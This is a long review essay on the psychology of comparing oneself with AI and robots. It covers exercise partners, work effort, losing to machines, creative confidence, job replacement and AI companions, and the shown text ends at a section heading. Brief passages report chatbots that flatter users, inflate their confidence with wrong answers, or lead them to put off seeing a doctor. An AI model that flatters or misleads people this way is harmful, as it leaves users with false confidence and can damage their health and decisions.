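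NASA paid for the longest test because it wants astronauts to keep exercising on the way to Mars. Feltz, Hill and colleagues (*Can Simulated Partners Boost Workout Effort in Long-Term Exercise?*, 2020) trained 41 adults on stationary bikes six days a week for 24 weeks. Some rode alone, some with a simulated partner that was always stronger, and some with one that was stronger only part of the time. Those with the always-stronger partner increased their effort over time, but not significantly more than those who rode alone. They did work harder than the solo riders in the last of four hard intervals (p = .02).

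Michigan State University (2020) announced this as evidence that a stronger simulated partner helps people keep up their intensity, and quoted Feltz saying that "it doesn't have to be a real someone". The university acknowledged that people without a partner also worked harder over time. With about 14 people in each group and several comparisons, one significant result in the hardest interval is weak evidence for the headline claim. The effect might still be real, because the last interval is when people are most tempted to ease off.

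Planks may show larger gains than cycling because someone holding a plank stops when it becomes too unpleasant, and a partner can persuade them to put up with it for a few more seconds. In the six-day cycling study, people were asked to ride at 75% or 90% of their maximum heart rate, which leaves much less room to try harder. They were also fit to begin with and had volunteered for a demanding programme.

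These later studies compared exercising with software to exercising alone, and none included a human partner. Only the 2014 experiment shows how far software falls short of a person.

### Working for a machine's benefit

Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2023), in *Peer effects in an automated world*, ran laboratory experiments on paid work in which people did their parts of a task one after another. People who worked with algorithms got less done than people who worked with other people, and the gap was larger when the team shared its pay.

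In the working-paper version, *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (2019), the same economists attribute the gap under team pay to a lack of altruism and social pressure when the teammate is a robot. Someone who slacks when pay is shared costs a colleague money, and the colleague may resent it. A robot has no wages to lose and won't resent the slacking. Under individual pay, the economists point to envy instead. A worker who sees a colleague earning more may speed up, but few people envy a robot's earnings. If so, employers lose some effort when workers don't compare themselves with higher-performing machines, even if the workers find this more pleasant.

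This fits the Snake experiments, where a partner's effort stopped affecting how long people persisted once they knew the partner was an algorithm. It also fits the largest review of the subject, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 146 studies where people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. People were clearly less willing to help a machine, for example by sharing money with it (g = −0.65).

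But on objective task performance, such as accuracy or speed, Zhou and colleagues found practically no difference between human and machine partners. The pooled effect across 23 studies was 0.008, with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.12. Self-rated engagement with the task did not differ significantly either (g = −0.06, 10 studies). These results seem hard to reconcile with the plank experiment, whose test statistics imply that the effect of a supposed human exceeded that of software by 0.85 to 1 standard deviation, far outside the pooled range.

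Part of the explanation is probably that the pooled studies mostly measured speed and accuracy on tasks that didn't require people to endure discomfort for a partner's sake. The plank experiment deliberately required this, and so did Corgnet and colleagues when they made workers share their pay. The plank result also comes from groups of only 30, so it may be an overestimate.

A human partner can also make performance worse, which would pull the average towards zero. In *Cognitive impact of social virtual reality*, participants did mental tasks while a virtual companion watched them. They reacted significantly more slowly, and were slightly less accurate, when a person controlled the companion than when an AI did. In a similar experiment over video calls, people did best with an AI-controlled companion and worst with a real person. Being watched by someone who can judge you may help you hold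 a plank but make it harder to think.

The studies in Zhou and colleagues' average date from 2003 to 2024, and many of their machines were scripted programs or were operated by a hidden researcher. The average may therefore not hold for a modern language model, which can claim to feel physically tired itself.

### Losing to a machine

One test of people's motivation against a rival is whether the loser wants to play again. Yokoi and Nakayachi had people play games that depended on both ability and luck. Some participants knew they were playing an AI, and others believed they were playing another participant. In two experiments, with 571 and 564 people, losers were less willing to challenge the AI again than to challenge a supposed person.

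They expected to win about as often against either opponent, so they hadn't concluded that the AI was unbeatable. In both cases, they blamed bad luck more than anyone's ability. A rematch against a person may offer something that a rematch against software doesn't, such as the satisfaction of getting even. Zhou and colleagues found that people were more satisfied when they competed or argued with a machine than with a person (g = 0.49, based on only six studies), which seems to point the other way. The findings may be compatible, because a contest with nothing personal at stake can be pleasant enough at the time but give people little reason to return.

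*Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, 2019) tested how hard people try during a contest by setting 60 people at Cornell University against a robot arm at a deliberately tedious task. Each competitor counted the Gs in strings of 20 letters and put a block in the bin with the right number. Everyone played ten two-minute rounds. The researchers varied the robot's speed at random from round to round, so it got from about 5 to 45 answers right, while people averaged about 20.

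The person's chance of winning the prize, which was between $0.10 and $3.80, depended on the gap between their score and the robot's. Equal scores gave a 50% chance, and each point ahead or behind raised or lowered it by one percentage point. Someone who scored 20 had a 65% chance of winning against the slowest robot and had a 25% chance against the fastest.

An extra point was therefore worth the same against a fast robot as against a slow one, so a person who cared only about expected money would ignore the robot's speed. But people did slightly worse against faster robots. When the robot's score rose from 5 to 45, the human score fell by 1.72 points on average, or 8.4% (p = .002). Economists call this a discouragement effect.

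Kshirsagar and colleagues had predicted it from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In the model they used, people judge the result against what they had expected, and the value of a round is

U = pv − (λ − 1)p(1 − p)v − C

Here p is the chance of winning, v is the prize, C is the burden of the effort, and λ is how many times as much a loss hurts as an equal gain pleases. The middle term is the expected disappointment, which is highest when the chance of winning is 50%. Trying harder exposes people who are well behind to more disappointment because it raises their hopes, while it makes the win more secure for people who are ahead. If losses hurt twice as much as gains please, then with a $2 prize an extra percentage point in the chance of winning is worth about 2.6 cents to someone with a 65% chance and only 1 cent to someone with a 25% chance. Without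 loss aversion, it is worth 2 cents to both.

The model implies that people will try harder for bigger prizes, and that a fast robot will discourage them more when more money is at stake. The experiment showed no clear sign of either. Kshirsagar and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to win each round regardless of the prize. Every five seconds, a robotic voice also announced the current chance of winning, which may have focused them on the odds rather than the money.

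Participants' written comments afterwards mostly fit the discouragement effect. One wrote that when the robot slowed down, "that's when I started going faster". But a minority tried hardest when furthest behind. Few described the robot as if it were a person. One called it "just a counter going up at a steady rate", much as the Lausanne interviewees had talked about an AI teammate's steps.

Strong rivals seem to discourage people whether they are humans or robots. The robot contest's design came from an earlier contest between two people, run by the economists David Gill and Victoria Prowse. Kshirsagar and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that each extra point by the first player lowered the second player's score by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.043 for the robot. The two contests used different tasks, and the human figure is not statistically significant (p = .089), so the close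 match is partly a coincidence. Still, there is no sign here that a human rival discourages people more or less than a robot does. People may be responding to their odds of winning, which are equally poor against a person or a machine that is equally far ahead.

Discouragement also appears on a larger scale in commercial games. In one multiplayer online racing game, players raced less and performed worse on average against AI-powered opponents than against older, rule-based ones that follow a fixed script. A smarter machine can therefore put players off more than a simple one, but the finding doesn't show how either compares with a human rival. The AI opponents made races more intense, which drove players away, and more immersive, which drew them in, but the effect of intensity was larger on average.

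### When a machine does motivate people

A faster machine seems to stop discouraging people when its success helps them. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, repeated the letter-counting task with 60 new participants and changed one rule, so that the robot's points raised the person's chance of winning the prize instead of lowering it. If the person scored 20 and the robot scored 45, the person's chance was now 65%, compared with 25% under the earlier rule.

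The discouragement disappeared. Each extra robot point now raised the human score by an average of 0.023, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference from the earlier contest was clear, though (0.066, with a standard error of 0.023), as the loss-aversion model predicts. Dreyfuss and colleagues also take this as evidence against a simpler explanation, in which people treat the robot's score as a target and give up when it looks too high. But people may well stop treating the score as a target once it works in their favour, so the discouragement could disappear under that explanation too. A clear increase in effort would have settled the question, but the experiment didn't quite find one.

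Shared stakes may therefore make a strong machine harmless without inspiring people to try harder. A shared result gives people a reason to welcome the machine's success, but no colleague to let down. Dreyfuss and colleagues had no human comparison group, and Corgnet and colleagues found that people fall furthest short of what they would do for a human colleague when pay is shared.

The machine's ability may also matter, but the evidence is patchy. Samendinger, Bruneau and colleagues (2021), in *Motivation in Team Exergames*, asked 176 students to hold planks alone or with a software partner who was slightly, moderately or much stronger. Only students with the moderately stronger partner held planks longer than those exercising alone, by somewhere between 4 and 38 seconds. The overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = .093), so this result needs repeating before anyone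 designs an app around it. It does agree with earlier work on human partners, in which a moderate gap in ability worked better than a small or large one.

The best level appears to be lower for opponents. In the racing game, players stayed most engaged when the AI was about as good as they were, and performed best when it was worse. AI opponents succeeded most clearly in PUBG: Battlegrounds, an online shooting game in which dozens of players fight to be the last one alive. Newcomers kept dying early and leaving, so in 2020 its developer began adding AI players to some matches, tuned to be slightly worse than the average person.

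Zhechao Yang of George Mason University and two colleagues followed 3,798 players from December 2019 to August 2020. According to the university's *Fake it until they make it* (2026), people who met the AI players spent 49.3% more time in the game each week than people who did not, and played 16.7% more matches. They also spent 27.7% more time playing with friends. Players of every skill level played more, but *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, the journal article on the study, reports that novices gained most. The study period included the first pandemic lockdowns, when many people played more games. Comparing the two groups accounts for this only if lockdown affected both equally.

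The players knew that some opponents were artificial but couldn't tell which ones, according to University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026). A newcomer who won a fight could therefore believe she had beaten a person. Yang thinks this mattered because a win over an obviously artificial opponent would feel less valuable. Nobody tested this with labelled opponents, so it remains a guess, but the plank experiment makes it a reasonable one. The unlabelled opponents also make PUBG a poor guide to AI companions, which usually identify themselves as AI.

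An opponent's closeness can matter even when the opponent is a person. In *How do virtual exercise technology and social presence influence motivation to exercise?*, Sitsky, Crowther and colleagues (2026) had 24 young adults cycle a three-kilometre virtual course. Their average power rose from 114 to 150 watts when they could see the avatar of a second rider, whom they knew to be another participant in the same room, although nobody had asked them to race. The riders didn't know that the software kept their avatars near each other whatever their real speeds. So neither rider faced the hopeless gap that led some of the Lausanne interviewees to stop looking at the leaderboard. An AI rider could keep pace in the same way, but the experiment didn't include one, so it can't show how much of the extra 36 watts depended on knowing that the other rider was a person.

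The remaining differences may depend on people's own attitudes to competition. In the racing game, highly skilled players and those who played mainly to compete took better to AI opponents than other players did. But in the robot contest, people who scored higher on a competitiveness questionnaire didn't work significantly harder, and a fast robot discouraged them about as much as anyone else. However, sixty students paid $10 each are a small sample for finding personality differences, and few people care much about counting Gs. Even in the racing game, players were most engaged when a moderate share of their opponents were AI, and engagement fell as that share grew further.

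## Does being outperformed by an AI hurt less than being outperformed by a person?

Experiments on effort don't show how a comparison affects people's view of themselves, because someone can try just as hard against a stronger rival and still think less of herself afterward. With AI, the effect depends a lot on how good people think it is at the task. People feel more confident about their own creative work after seeing an AI's than after seeing a person's, because they assume that AI is the weaker creator. When a machine visibly beats them, they can feel worse about themselves. But they expect that losing a job to a machine would hurt their self-worth less than losing it to another person.

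Few researchers have compared the same defeat by an AI and by a person. Those who did mostly asked people to imagine losing, while researchers who arranged real defeats did not include a human rival.

### The same joke with two labels

*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports eleven experiments with 6,801 people in the United States and Britain. In most of them, everyone saw the same piece of creative work, but half were told that generative AI had made it and half that another survey-taker had. Participants then rated how far they thought they could have done better, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The last column of the table gives the gap between the two groups' average ratings in standard deviations.

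| Work shown | AI label | Human label | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about an antidepressant | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Pencil drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Short story | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 | about 0 |

The AI label raised participants' confidence for every kind of creative work. The poem was by Robert Frost, one of the best-known American poets, yet people rated their chances of beating it higher when they thought a machine had written it. Most of the averages were below 4, the middle of the scale, so participants generally doubted that they could outdo an AI, but they doubted it less than they doubted that they could outdo a person.

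The main experiments had no group that saw the work without a label or saw no work, so they can't show whether the AI label raised people's confidence or the human label lowered it. Gerber and colleagues found that people usually feel worse about themselves after comparing themselves with someone better. The AI label may therefore only have spared participants a small loss of confidence. In that case, an AI's good work would still hurt less than a person's, but it wouldn't make people more confident.

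The extra confidence made people more willing to write. After reading the story, participants learned that they could write their own from the same outline. Of those who thought an AI had written the story, 23.5% said yes, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had (p = .022, about 200 people per group). Reich and Teeny counted offers to write, not finished stories, since people who said yes could still leave without writing anything.

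In the caption experiment, all 401 participants saw a captioned cartoon of a mouse pointing a revolver at a cat, and then wrote their own caption. People who had seen the caption labelled as AI-written rated their own captions as funnier than the other group rated theirs (3.52 against 3.16). Three assistants who didn't know which group anyone was in found neither group's captions very funny, and found no difference between them (1.92 against 1.98).

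Reich and Teeny suggest that teachers could use this, for example by showing nervous students an AI's personal essay rather than another student's. That seems a reasonable way to help someone start writing. But Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* links believing that AI did the creative part of a task to less effort and less sense of meaning, so a student's willingness to start may not last once they are writing.

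### Why the AI looks like the weaker creator

Reich and Teeny explain the effect as a downward comparison. People think of creativity as a human trait that depends on emotion and experience, so they assume a machine has less of it and see themselves more favourably by contrast. The ratings fit this account. Participants rated the supposed AI joke-writer's sense of humour 3.94 and the supposed human's 4.57. The gap in perceived skill was wider for the drawing (4.63 against 5.78). Participants who thought less of the creator's ability also tended to be more confident about their own.

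That last pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two ratings are nearly the same judgement. People who think a writer has no sense of humour will also think they could write a funnier joke themselves. Reich and Teeny acknowledge the limits of this kind of statistical analysis, so they also tested the explanation by changing the task. Half of 802 participants read the short story about rain, and the other half read a factual paragraph about rain. For the story, the AI label raised confidence by about a point, as before. For the paragraph, the label made no difference, and participants rated the AI and the human as about equally good at writing it (5.04 and 5.19).

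People's opinion of the creator therefore seems to matter. But for the factual paragraph, people thought the AI was as good as a person. Reich and Teeny didn't test an AI that people thought was better, which is when comparison should hurt.

The quality of the work also affected confidence far more than whether it was labelled as AI-made. In another experiment with 802 people, some participants saw a weak caption ("Back up, cat") and others saw one that an earlier group had found much funnier. Confidence was 4.11 after the weak caption and 2.71 after the strong one, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations. The AI label changed confidence by only 0.24 standard deviations, and by about the same amount for both captions. So an AI that writes a very good joke will probably lower people's confidence more than a person who writes a bad one.

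Two supplementary experiments, with 800 people each, partly show what might happen as models improve and people notice. Reich and Teeny described the creator to some participants as having more emotional depth, or more authenticity, and to others as having less. Participants were less confident when the creator was described as having more of either, whether it was an AI or a human. People can therefore revise their view of AI, as they would of a person. If they come to see it as an equal in creative work, the boost should disappear, as it did for the factual paragraph, and if they come to see it as better, comparing themselves with it should start to lower their confidence.

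Some evidence suggests that the belief is slow to change. In the poem experiment, people who knew generative AI well or had seen a lot of its output weren't significantly less confident than others. In the two supplementary experiments, people were still more confident on average with the AI label than with the human label. However, Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025, when models were much weaker than today's, so the gap could be smaller now.

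### Reading a chatbot's advice

People can have a low opinion of AI even when they prefer its work. *Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025) reports five experiments with 1,195 people, mostly about dating advice, the topic on which participants most wanted to hear from a human. In one, 168 people compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from a person, without knowing which was which. They rated ChatGPT's advice higher in both quality (6.02 against 4.98) and authenticity (6.01 against 5.62). In another, everyone read ChatGPT's advice, but some believed that an online worker had written it. Those who knew the real source rated it less authentic (5.02 against 5.78).

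Osborne and Bailey then asked people to write their own advice. Some wrote and rated theirs before reading ChatGPT's, and others did so afterwards. People who read ChatGPT's advice first rated their own as less authentic than the others did (6.18 against 6.45, d = 0.35), but not as less effective or lower in quality. The researchers repeated the experiment but told participants that a person had written ChatGPT's text. This time participants thought the text was better than their own (6.01 against 5.34 for quality), yet reading it first made no significant difference to how they rated their own advice.

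At face value, Osborne and Bailey's result contradicts Reich and Teeny, because an AI's advice lowered people's view of their own work and advice presented as a person's didn't. Osborne and Bailey attribute the drop to social comparison. But participants who knew they were reading ChatGPT rated its advice much less authentic than their own (5.25 against 6.31), so contrast should have made their own advice seem more authentic, not less.

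Another explanation is that people who read ChatGPT's answer first borrowed from it, and that borrowing from a machine feels more like cheating than borrowing from a person. The experiments didn't test this. The fall was also small. The contrast between AI and human is based on one experiment that found a significant effect and another that didn't, which is weak evidence of a difference. The dating question contained the word "authentic", which may have drawn attention to it, although the main results held in a follow-up experiment on personal development that left the word out.

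Neither team found that AI work makes people think they are less able. Reich and Teeny found that people were more confident after seeing an AI's work than after seeing a person's, and Osborne and Bailey found no change in how good people thought their own advice was. But reading a joke or some advice is a mild form of comparison, because nobody is told whose work was better.

### Imagining defeat at poker

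In *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness to Collaborate*, Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025) asked 797 people to imagine finishing a poker tournament, having done either as well as their opponent or worse. The opponent was either a person or an AI. Participants then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task.

In *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, Lorenz Graf-Vlachy reports that participants preferred to work with an AI rather than a person, whatever the result of their poker game. But they trusted the AI less, and were less willing to work with it, when it had beaten them than when it had only matched them. They doubted the winning AI's goodwill and integrity and, surprisingly, also rated it as less competent.

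Graf-Vlachy's explanation is that people who lose to an AI feel envy, self-doubt or a threat to their self-esteem, and protect themselves by keeping their distance from the winner, as Tesser's theory predicts. That would account for the odd result on competence, because belittling the winner is one way to feel better about losing. But poker may also be part of the reason, because good players bluff. An AI that wins has shown that it can deceive people, so someone could sensibly trust it less without envying it.

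The fall in trust comes from comparing an AI that won with an AI that drew, so it also doesn't show that losing to an AI hurts more than losing to a person. If anything, the general preference for AI suggests that participants would still rather work with the AI that beat them than with a person who had. *Do I want to work with this AI?* (Asbach, 2024), the doctoral thesis that includes the poker experiment, also reports a separate experiment in which people competed just as irrationally whether a person or an AI was helping their opponent.

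There is little evidence that people envy AI. Corgnet and colleagues suggested that workers slow down beside robots partly because they don't envy a robot's earnings, while Graf-Vlachy suggests that poker players distrust an AI because they do envy its success. Both use envy to explain something else they measured, which was work output in the first study and trust in the second. They could both be right, because a robot doesn't benefit from its wages, but someone still loses when an AI wins at poker. The preprint *How Does Collective Self-esteem Influence Confrontational Behaviors and Emotional Responses* reports that people feel less threatened and have fewer aggressive thoughts when they compete against computers than against other people, which makes a strong reaction to AI seem less likely.

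### Losing to a machine for real

In *Who's Better?*, Yaar and Erel (2025) asked 66 students at Reichman University in Israel to walk around ten cardboard cubes outdoors and count certain symbols printed on them. A robot dog searched the same cubes for different symbols. A hidden researcher controlled the robot so that it finished before the student, at the same time or afterwards. Nobody told the students that they were competing.

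Students who finished behind the robot reported lower self-esteem at that moment than the others. The robot's speed accounted for about 31% of the variation in self-esteem scores, a large effect. Those who lost to the robot also counted the symbols less accurately than those who had beaten it, although the task was easy. Most of the 18 students who talked about their feelings described stress, frustration or self-doubt. One said the robot "made me question myself". Four were more positive, including one who said it gave them "a motivation to win".

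Yaar and Erel also tried to measure self-efficacy (people's belief that they can succeed at something) indirectly, by having the students decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Most people react more slowly to unpleasant words that have nothing to do with their situation. Students who had tied with the robot or beaten it were slower to recognise words such as "difficulty" than neutral words such as "door", but students who had lost to it recognised both about equally quickly. The researchers conclude that failure was already on the losers' minds. This evidence is weaker than the questionnaire because the result barely reached significance (p = .049) and depends on a long chain of reasoning about reaction times.

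Students felt as good after a draw with the robot as after a win. Yaar and Erel think this is because students expected the robot to be better, so keeping up with it was an achievement. If so, this is evidence that people can mind losing to a machine even when they already believe it is superior. One student explained her defeat by saying that a robot is always accurate "and I am not", but the students who lost still felt worse.

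The experiment had no group of students who searched alone, so it can't show whether a fast robot lowered self-esteem or the other robots raised it. It also had no human searcher, so we don't know whether a fast person would have hurt more. With 22 students in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

The psychologists Nicolas Spatola and Alice Normand found a more positive outcome with a less physical opponent. According to Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test*, about 75 students took part in each of their experiments. In one, students solved puzzles from an intelligence test while an "artificial agent", which was actually a recording of a pulsating blob, appeared to solve them too. After 24 puzzles, the researchers gave some students invented scores that put the agent ahead, others invented scores that put it behind, and the rest no scores. All the students then did a second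 round.

Students who thought they were losing to the agent did better in the second round than both other groups, giving correct answers faster but not more often. Only students who didn't feel threatened by the agent or uncomfortable with it improved. Spatola and Normand compare these students' experience to playing a video game, where the computer sets a standard to beat and losing doesn't reflect much on the player.

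The students who felt threatened were more likely to believe that artificial agents can improve, and therefore to expect the gap to widen. This fits Richard Smith's idea that people's reaction to someone better depends on whether they think they can catch up. It is also a reason to expect machines to become more threatening over time, since people now have good grounds to believe AI will keep improving. But Spatola and Normand did not assign students to feel threatened, so the threatened students may have differed in other ways, such as being less sure of themselves from the start. Their experiments also had no human opponent.

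### Losing a job to a robot

The clearest evidence that a machine's success hurts less than a person's comes from research on job loss. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, asked people to imagine a company replacing its staff with either new employees or robots. Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports that the research involved almost 2,000 people in North America and Europe, and that 67% of participants preferred the company to hire people when they imagined this happening to others. When they imagined losing their own job, only 40% did, so most would rather lose it to a robot.

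Reactions such as sadness, anger and frustration followed the same pattern. Participants felt worse when other people lost their jobs to robots than to humans, but the opposite was true of their own jobs. Granulo and colleagues trace the reversal to two worries. Losing a job to another person threatens someone's self-worth more, because it suggests the employer found somebody better. Losing it to a robot reflects less on the worker but makes the future look bleaker, because a robot may also be able to do the next job she applies for. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) explains that the threat to self-worth consistently outweighed the economic worry. That threat only matters to someone whose own job is at risk, which is why observers choose differently.

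In the Technical University of Munich's *Study assesses psychological impact of job losses through technology*, Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, concludes that people who lose their jobs to robots need new skills more than help with self-esteem. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the participants only imagined losing their jobs. Someone who has been out of work for six months may feel worthless whether a person or a robot replaced her.

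Two other groups have since studied related situations, though neither repeated the original experiments exactly. At the Rotman School of Management in Toronto, participants who imagined receiving lower performance ratings than their robot co-workers felt that their jobs were under threat, and reported less commitment to the company and less job satisfaction. Making the robots look more human didn't help. Participants who imagined human co-workers outperforming them also felt bad, but only robots made people feel threatened when nobody had directly compared them with their co-workers. This fits Granulo and colleagues' conclusion that robots threaten people's livelihoods, even when they don't make people feel inferior.

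The other study, Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026), describes an experiment in which people received a rejection for an online job application from either a person or an algorithm. Their immediate emotions didn't differ significantly, although the difference in negative emotions was nearly significant (d = −0.33, p = .070). But people brooded and blamed themselves more after a rejection from a person. This isn't strictly a case of being outperformed, because the algorithm wasn't competing with the applicants. Still, the self-blame matches what Granulo and colleagues found about self-worth, and brooding tends to last longer than initial disappointment.

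*Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China in spring 2026, who were training for work that AI can already do. Students who compared their abilities with AI's more often were more anxious about AI taking their jobs (a standardised coefficient of 0.42), and anxious students saw less value in their profession and training (−0.59). But students who compared themselves more often were also more eager to learn to use AI (0.32), and eager students saw more value in their profession (0.47). Comparison was also directly linked to seeing more value in the profession (0.33). Multiplying the coefficients along each indirect path and adding the direct link gives a total of about 0.23, so students who compared themselves with AI more often thought slightly better of their profession overall.

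The link between comparison and anxiety was stronger for students who saw AI as an obstacle to their development. Seeing AI as a welcome challenge didn't significantly strengthen the link between comparison and wanting to learn. In follow-up interviews with 20 students, reactions depended on the task and the standard they used to judge it. A student can be outperformed by an AI at summarising a press release without losing confidence in her ability to check whether the release is true.

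The researchers surveyed students only once, so anxious students may have compared themselves more, rather than comparison making them anxious. The survey also measured how often students compared themselves, not whether they thought they came out worse, and its questions about value concerned the profession, not students' self-esteem. The paper does cite earlier research in which more comparison with generative AI was associated with both a greater sense of threat to people's identity and higher self-esteem.

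### When a machine's success gets under people's skin

These results conflict less once we consider what people thought of the machine beforehand. In Reich and Teeny's experiments, people thought it was worse than a person at creative work, so comparing themselves with it was flattering. On factual tasks they thought it was equal, and the effect vanished. When the robot dog and the puzzle-solving agent visibly outperformed people, some felt worse and others tried harder. So people seem to react to AI much as they do to other people, depending on whether they see it as worse or better than themselves, but the same AI can be worse in one domain and better in another.

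Tesser's theory adds that a defeat should hurt more when the skill matters to the person's identity. Most of these participants had no stake in writing cartoon captions. A professional cartoonist has more at stake, and might not be comforted to learn that a better caption came from an AI. The journalism students were closest to this situation, and they reported both anxiety and motivation. But the robot dog result doesn't fit the theory well, because the robot lowered the self-esteem of students who can't have cared much about counting symbols on cubes. Perhaps the task was so easy that doing badly at it was embarrassing, whoever else was there.

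Tesser also thought that closeness makes defeat more painful, and this may be the main reason a machine's success hurts less than a person's. A colleague who gets your job is someone you know, or at least someone like you, and a robot is neither. If so, losing to an AI companion that a user talks to every night might hurt more than losing to a nameless program, because companions are designed to feel close. None of these experiments tested an AI that participants had known for more than a few minutes.

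The experiments that show most clearly that losing to AI hurts less than losing to a person have the least realistic defeats. People imagining that a robot has taken their job have to guess how they would feel, and may rely on a general belief, such as that machines don't count. The same belief was available to the students beside the robot dog, but it didn't protect them. A fair test would need real defeats, by both people and machines, on a task that participants care about.

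### Passing confidence and lasting self-esteem

Even a well-designed test of that kind would probably measure feelings only minutes after the defeat. Reich and Teeny, whose experiments took one to three minutes each, say future research should first establish how long the extra confidence lasts. Feeling able to write a better joke than a machine is also very different from liking oneself more in general or being less depressed.

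Confidence that people get from AI in other ways can last longer, although it is often misplaced. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people became more confident in their own judgement when an AI expressed more confidence, and stayed that way after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a separate experiment in which access to an AI that gave wrong answers raised people's confidence from 30% to 76% while their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%.

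In both cases, people adopted the AI's certainty rather than measuring themselves against it, so neither is social comparison. But they show that the same technology can raise confidence in one setting and lower it in another. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and people's sense of self, found reports of both effects. In one of the studies it covers, chatbots that encouraged people to reflect on their health made them feel more capable, but also led them to overestimate how well they could diagnose themselves and to put off seeing a doctor.

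There is little evidence on longer-term self-esteem. *It's better than me*, published in a journal for student research, reports a survey of 121 adults that found no significant link between frequent use of programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini and lower self-esteem about performance. A sample of that size could easily miss a weak link, and some frequent users may never compare themselves with the program.

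*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* comes closer to the situation of someone with an AI companion. Its 52 participants chatted repeatedly with a friendly AI and, in a separate condition, kept a journal. Their self-esteem was slightly lower after the chats than after the journal (2.63 against 2.72, d = −0.29, p = .045), while the other measures of wellbeing didn't differ significantly. In a second analysis, the data were almost equally likely with or without a real difference. Even if the difference is real, the journal may have raised self-esteem rather than the chats lowering it. Nothing suggests that participants were comparing themselves with the chatbot, which had no step count or test score to measure themselves against.

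## Do users judge their friends and partners against their AI companion?

An AI companion can set a standard through how it treats people, even if it has no step count or test score to compare with. It answers at once, doesn't get bored and rarely disagrees. Someone who gets used to this may begin to find friends slow, distracted or critical. Some users say they make this kind of relationship comparison.

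It is much less clear that these comparisons leave users less satisfied with other people. In the best experiment so far, people who talked to a flattering AI for three weeks were slightly less satisfied than people who talked to a neutral one, but they spent no less time with others. The evidence for the larger claim, that AI companions drive people away from one another, comes from interviews and from students' guesses about imaginary chatbots.

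### What people expect and what else they could have

Interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley proposed in 1959, is the closest fit for how people judge their relationships, whereas Festinger's theory is about how they judge themselves. Thibaut and Kelley argued that people compare a relationship with two standards. The comparison level is what someone has come to expect from a relationship, and it determines how satisfied they are. The comparison level for alternatives is the best they think they could get elsewhere, and it affects how committed they are. According to *Comparison processes in social exchange networks* (2010), research on power in relationships has concentrated almost entirely on alternatives and neglected expectations.

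If O is what someone gets out of a relationship, the theory comes down to two subtractions:

satisfaction = O − comparison level

dependence = O − comparison level for alternatives

Suppose the man whose brother needs two days to answer a message rates what he gets from his brother at 6 out of 10 and expects 5. He is content. If months with a companion raise his expectations to 7, he becomes dissatisfied, although his brother hasn't changed. But his expectations might stay at 5 while the companion becomes better to talk to about his worries than anyone else he knows. He would then be as happy with his brother as before, but need him less.

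People whose expectations have risen should therefore be less satisfied with the relationship, and someone who has found a better alternative should call the brother less often. Neither change has to end the relationship. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult later added that people also stay because of what they have already put in, such as shared years, a home or children.

All this assumes that people hold an AI and a friend or partner to the same standard, and they may not. Across six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that AI showed more empathy than people had expected, which made its support seem more effective. So an AI's sympathy may impress people partly because they expected so little, and they could be impressed by it without thinking less of their friends or partners.

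### Maleki's loop

Hamed Maleki, a master's student at the University of Wrocław, gives the fullest account of how relationship comparison might do harm. For *Beyond Dependency* (Maleki, 2025), he interviewed ten members of Generation Z who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. He thinks public debate has concentrated on dependency and overlooked comparison. In his account, people usually start because they lack something, such as company or relief from stress. Their use then reinforces itself in a loop, which the table shows alongside what his interviewees said.

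| Step in the loop | What interviewees said |
|---|---|
| Use leads to dependency | One called the chatbots a "happy pill" for difficult emotions |
| Dependency strengthens the bond | One considered the AI both a friend and a lover |
| The bond leads to comparison | One always compared the AI's character with real people's flaws |
| Comparison makes people disappointing | One wanted people to behave as the AI does; one said people didn't lift their mood as an AI does |
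| Disappointment leads to more use | One avoided interacting with people often; Maleki quotes nobody who used the app more as a result |

The interviews are good evidence that some users depend on a chatbot, love it, compare people with it and feel that people fall short. Maleki infers that each step leads to the next, and the claim that they form a loop depends on this inference. One interviewee turned to AI because friends and family had brushed them off when they vented, and the AI didn't. That person was disappointed with people before using the chatbot, so comparison with it can't have created the disappointment, though it may have made it worse.

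Maleki also expects the loop to end in deeper loneliness and isolation. Ten people's descriptions of their feelings can't establish that. Establishing it would take a study that followed users for months, starting before they became attached. He also doesn't report how many of the ten made comparisons.

### Partners who fall short

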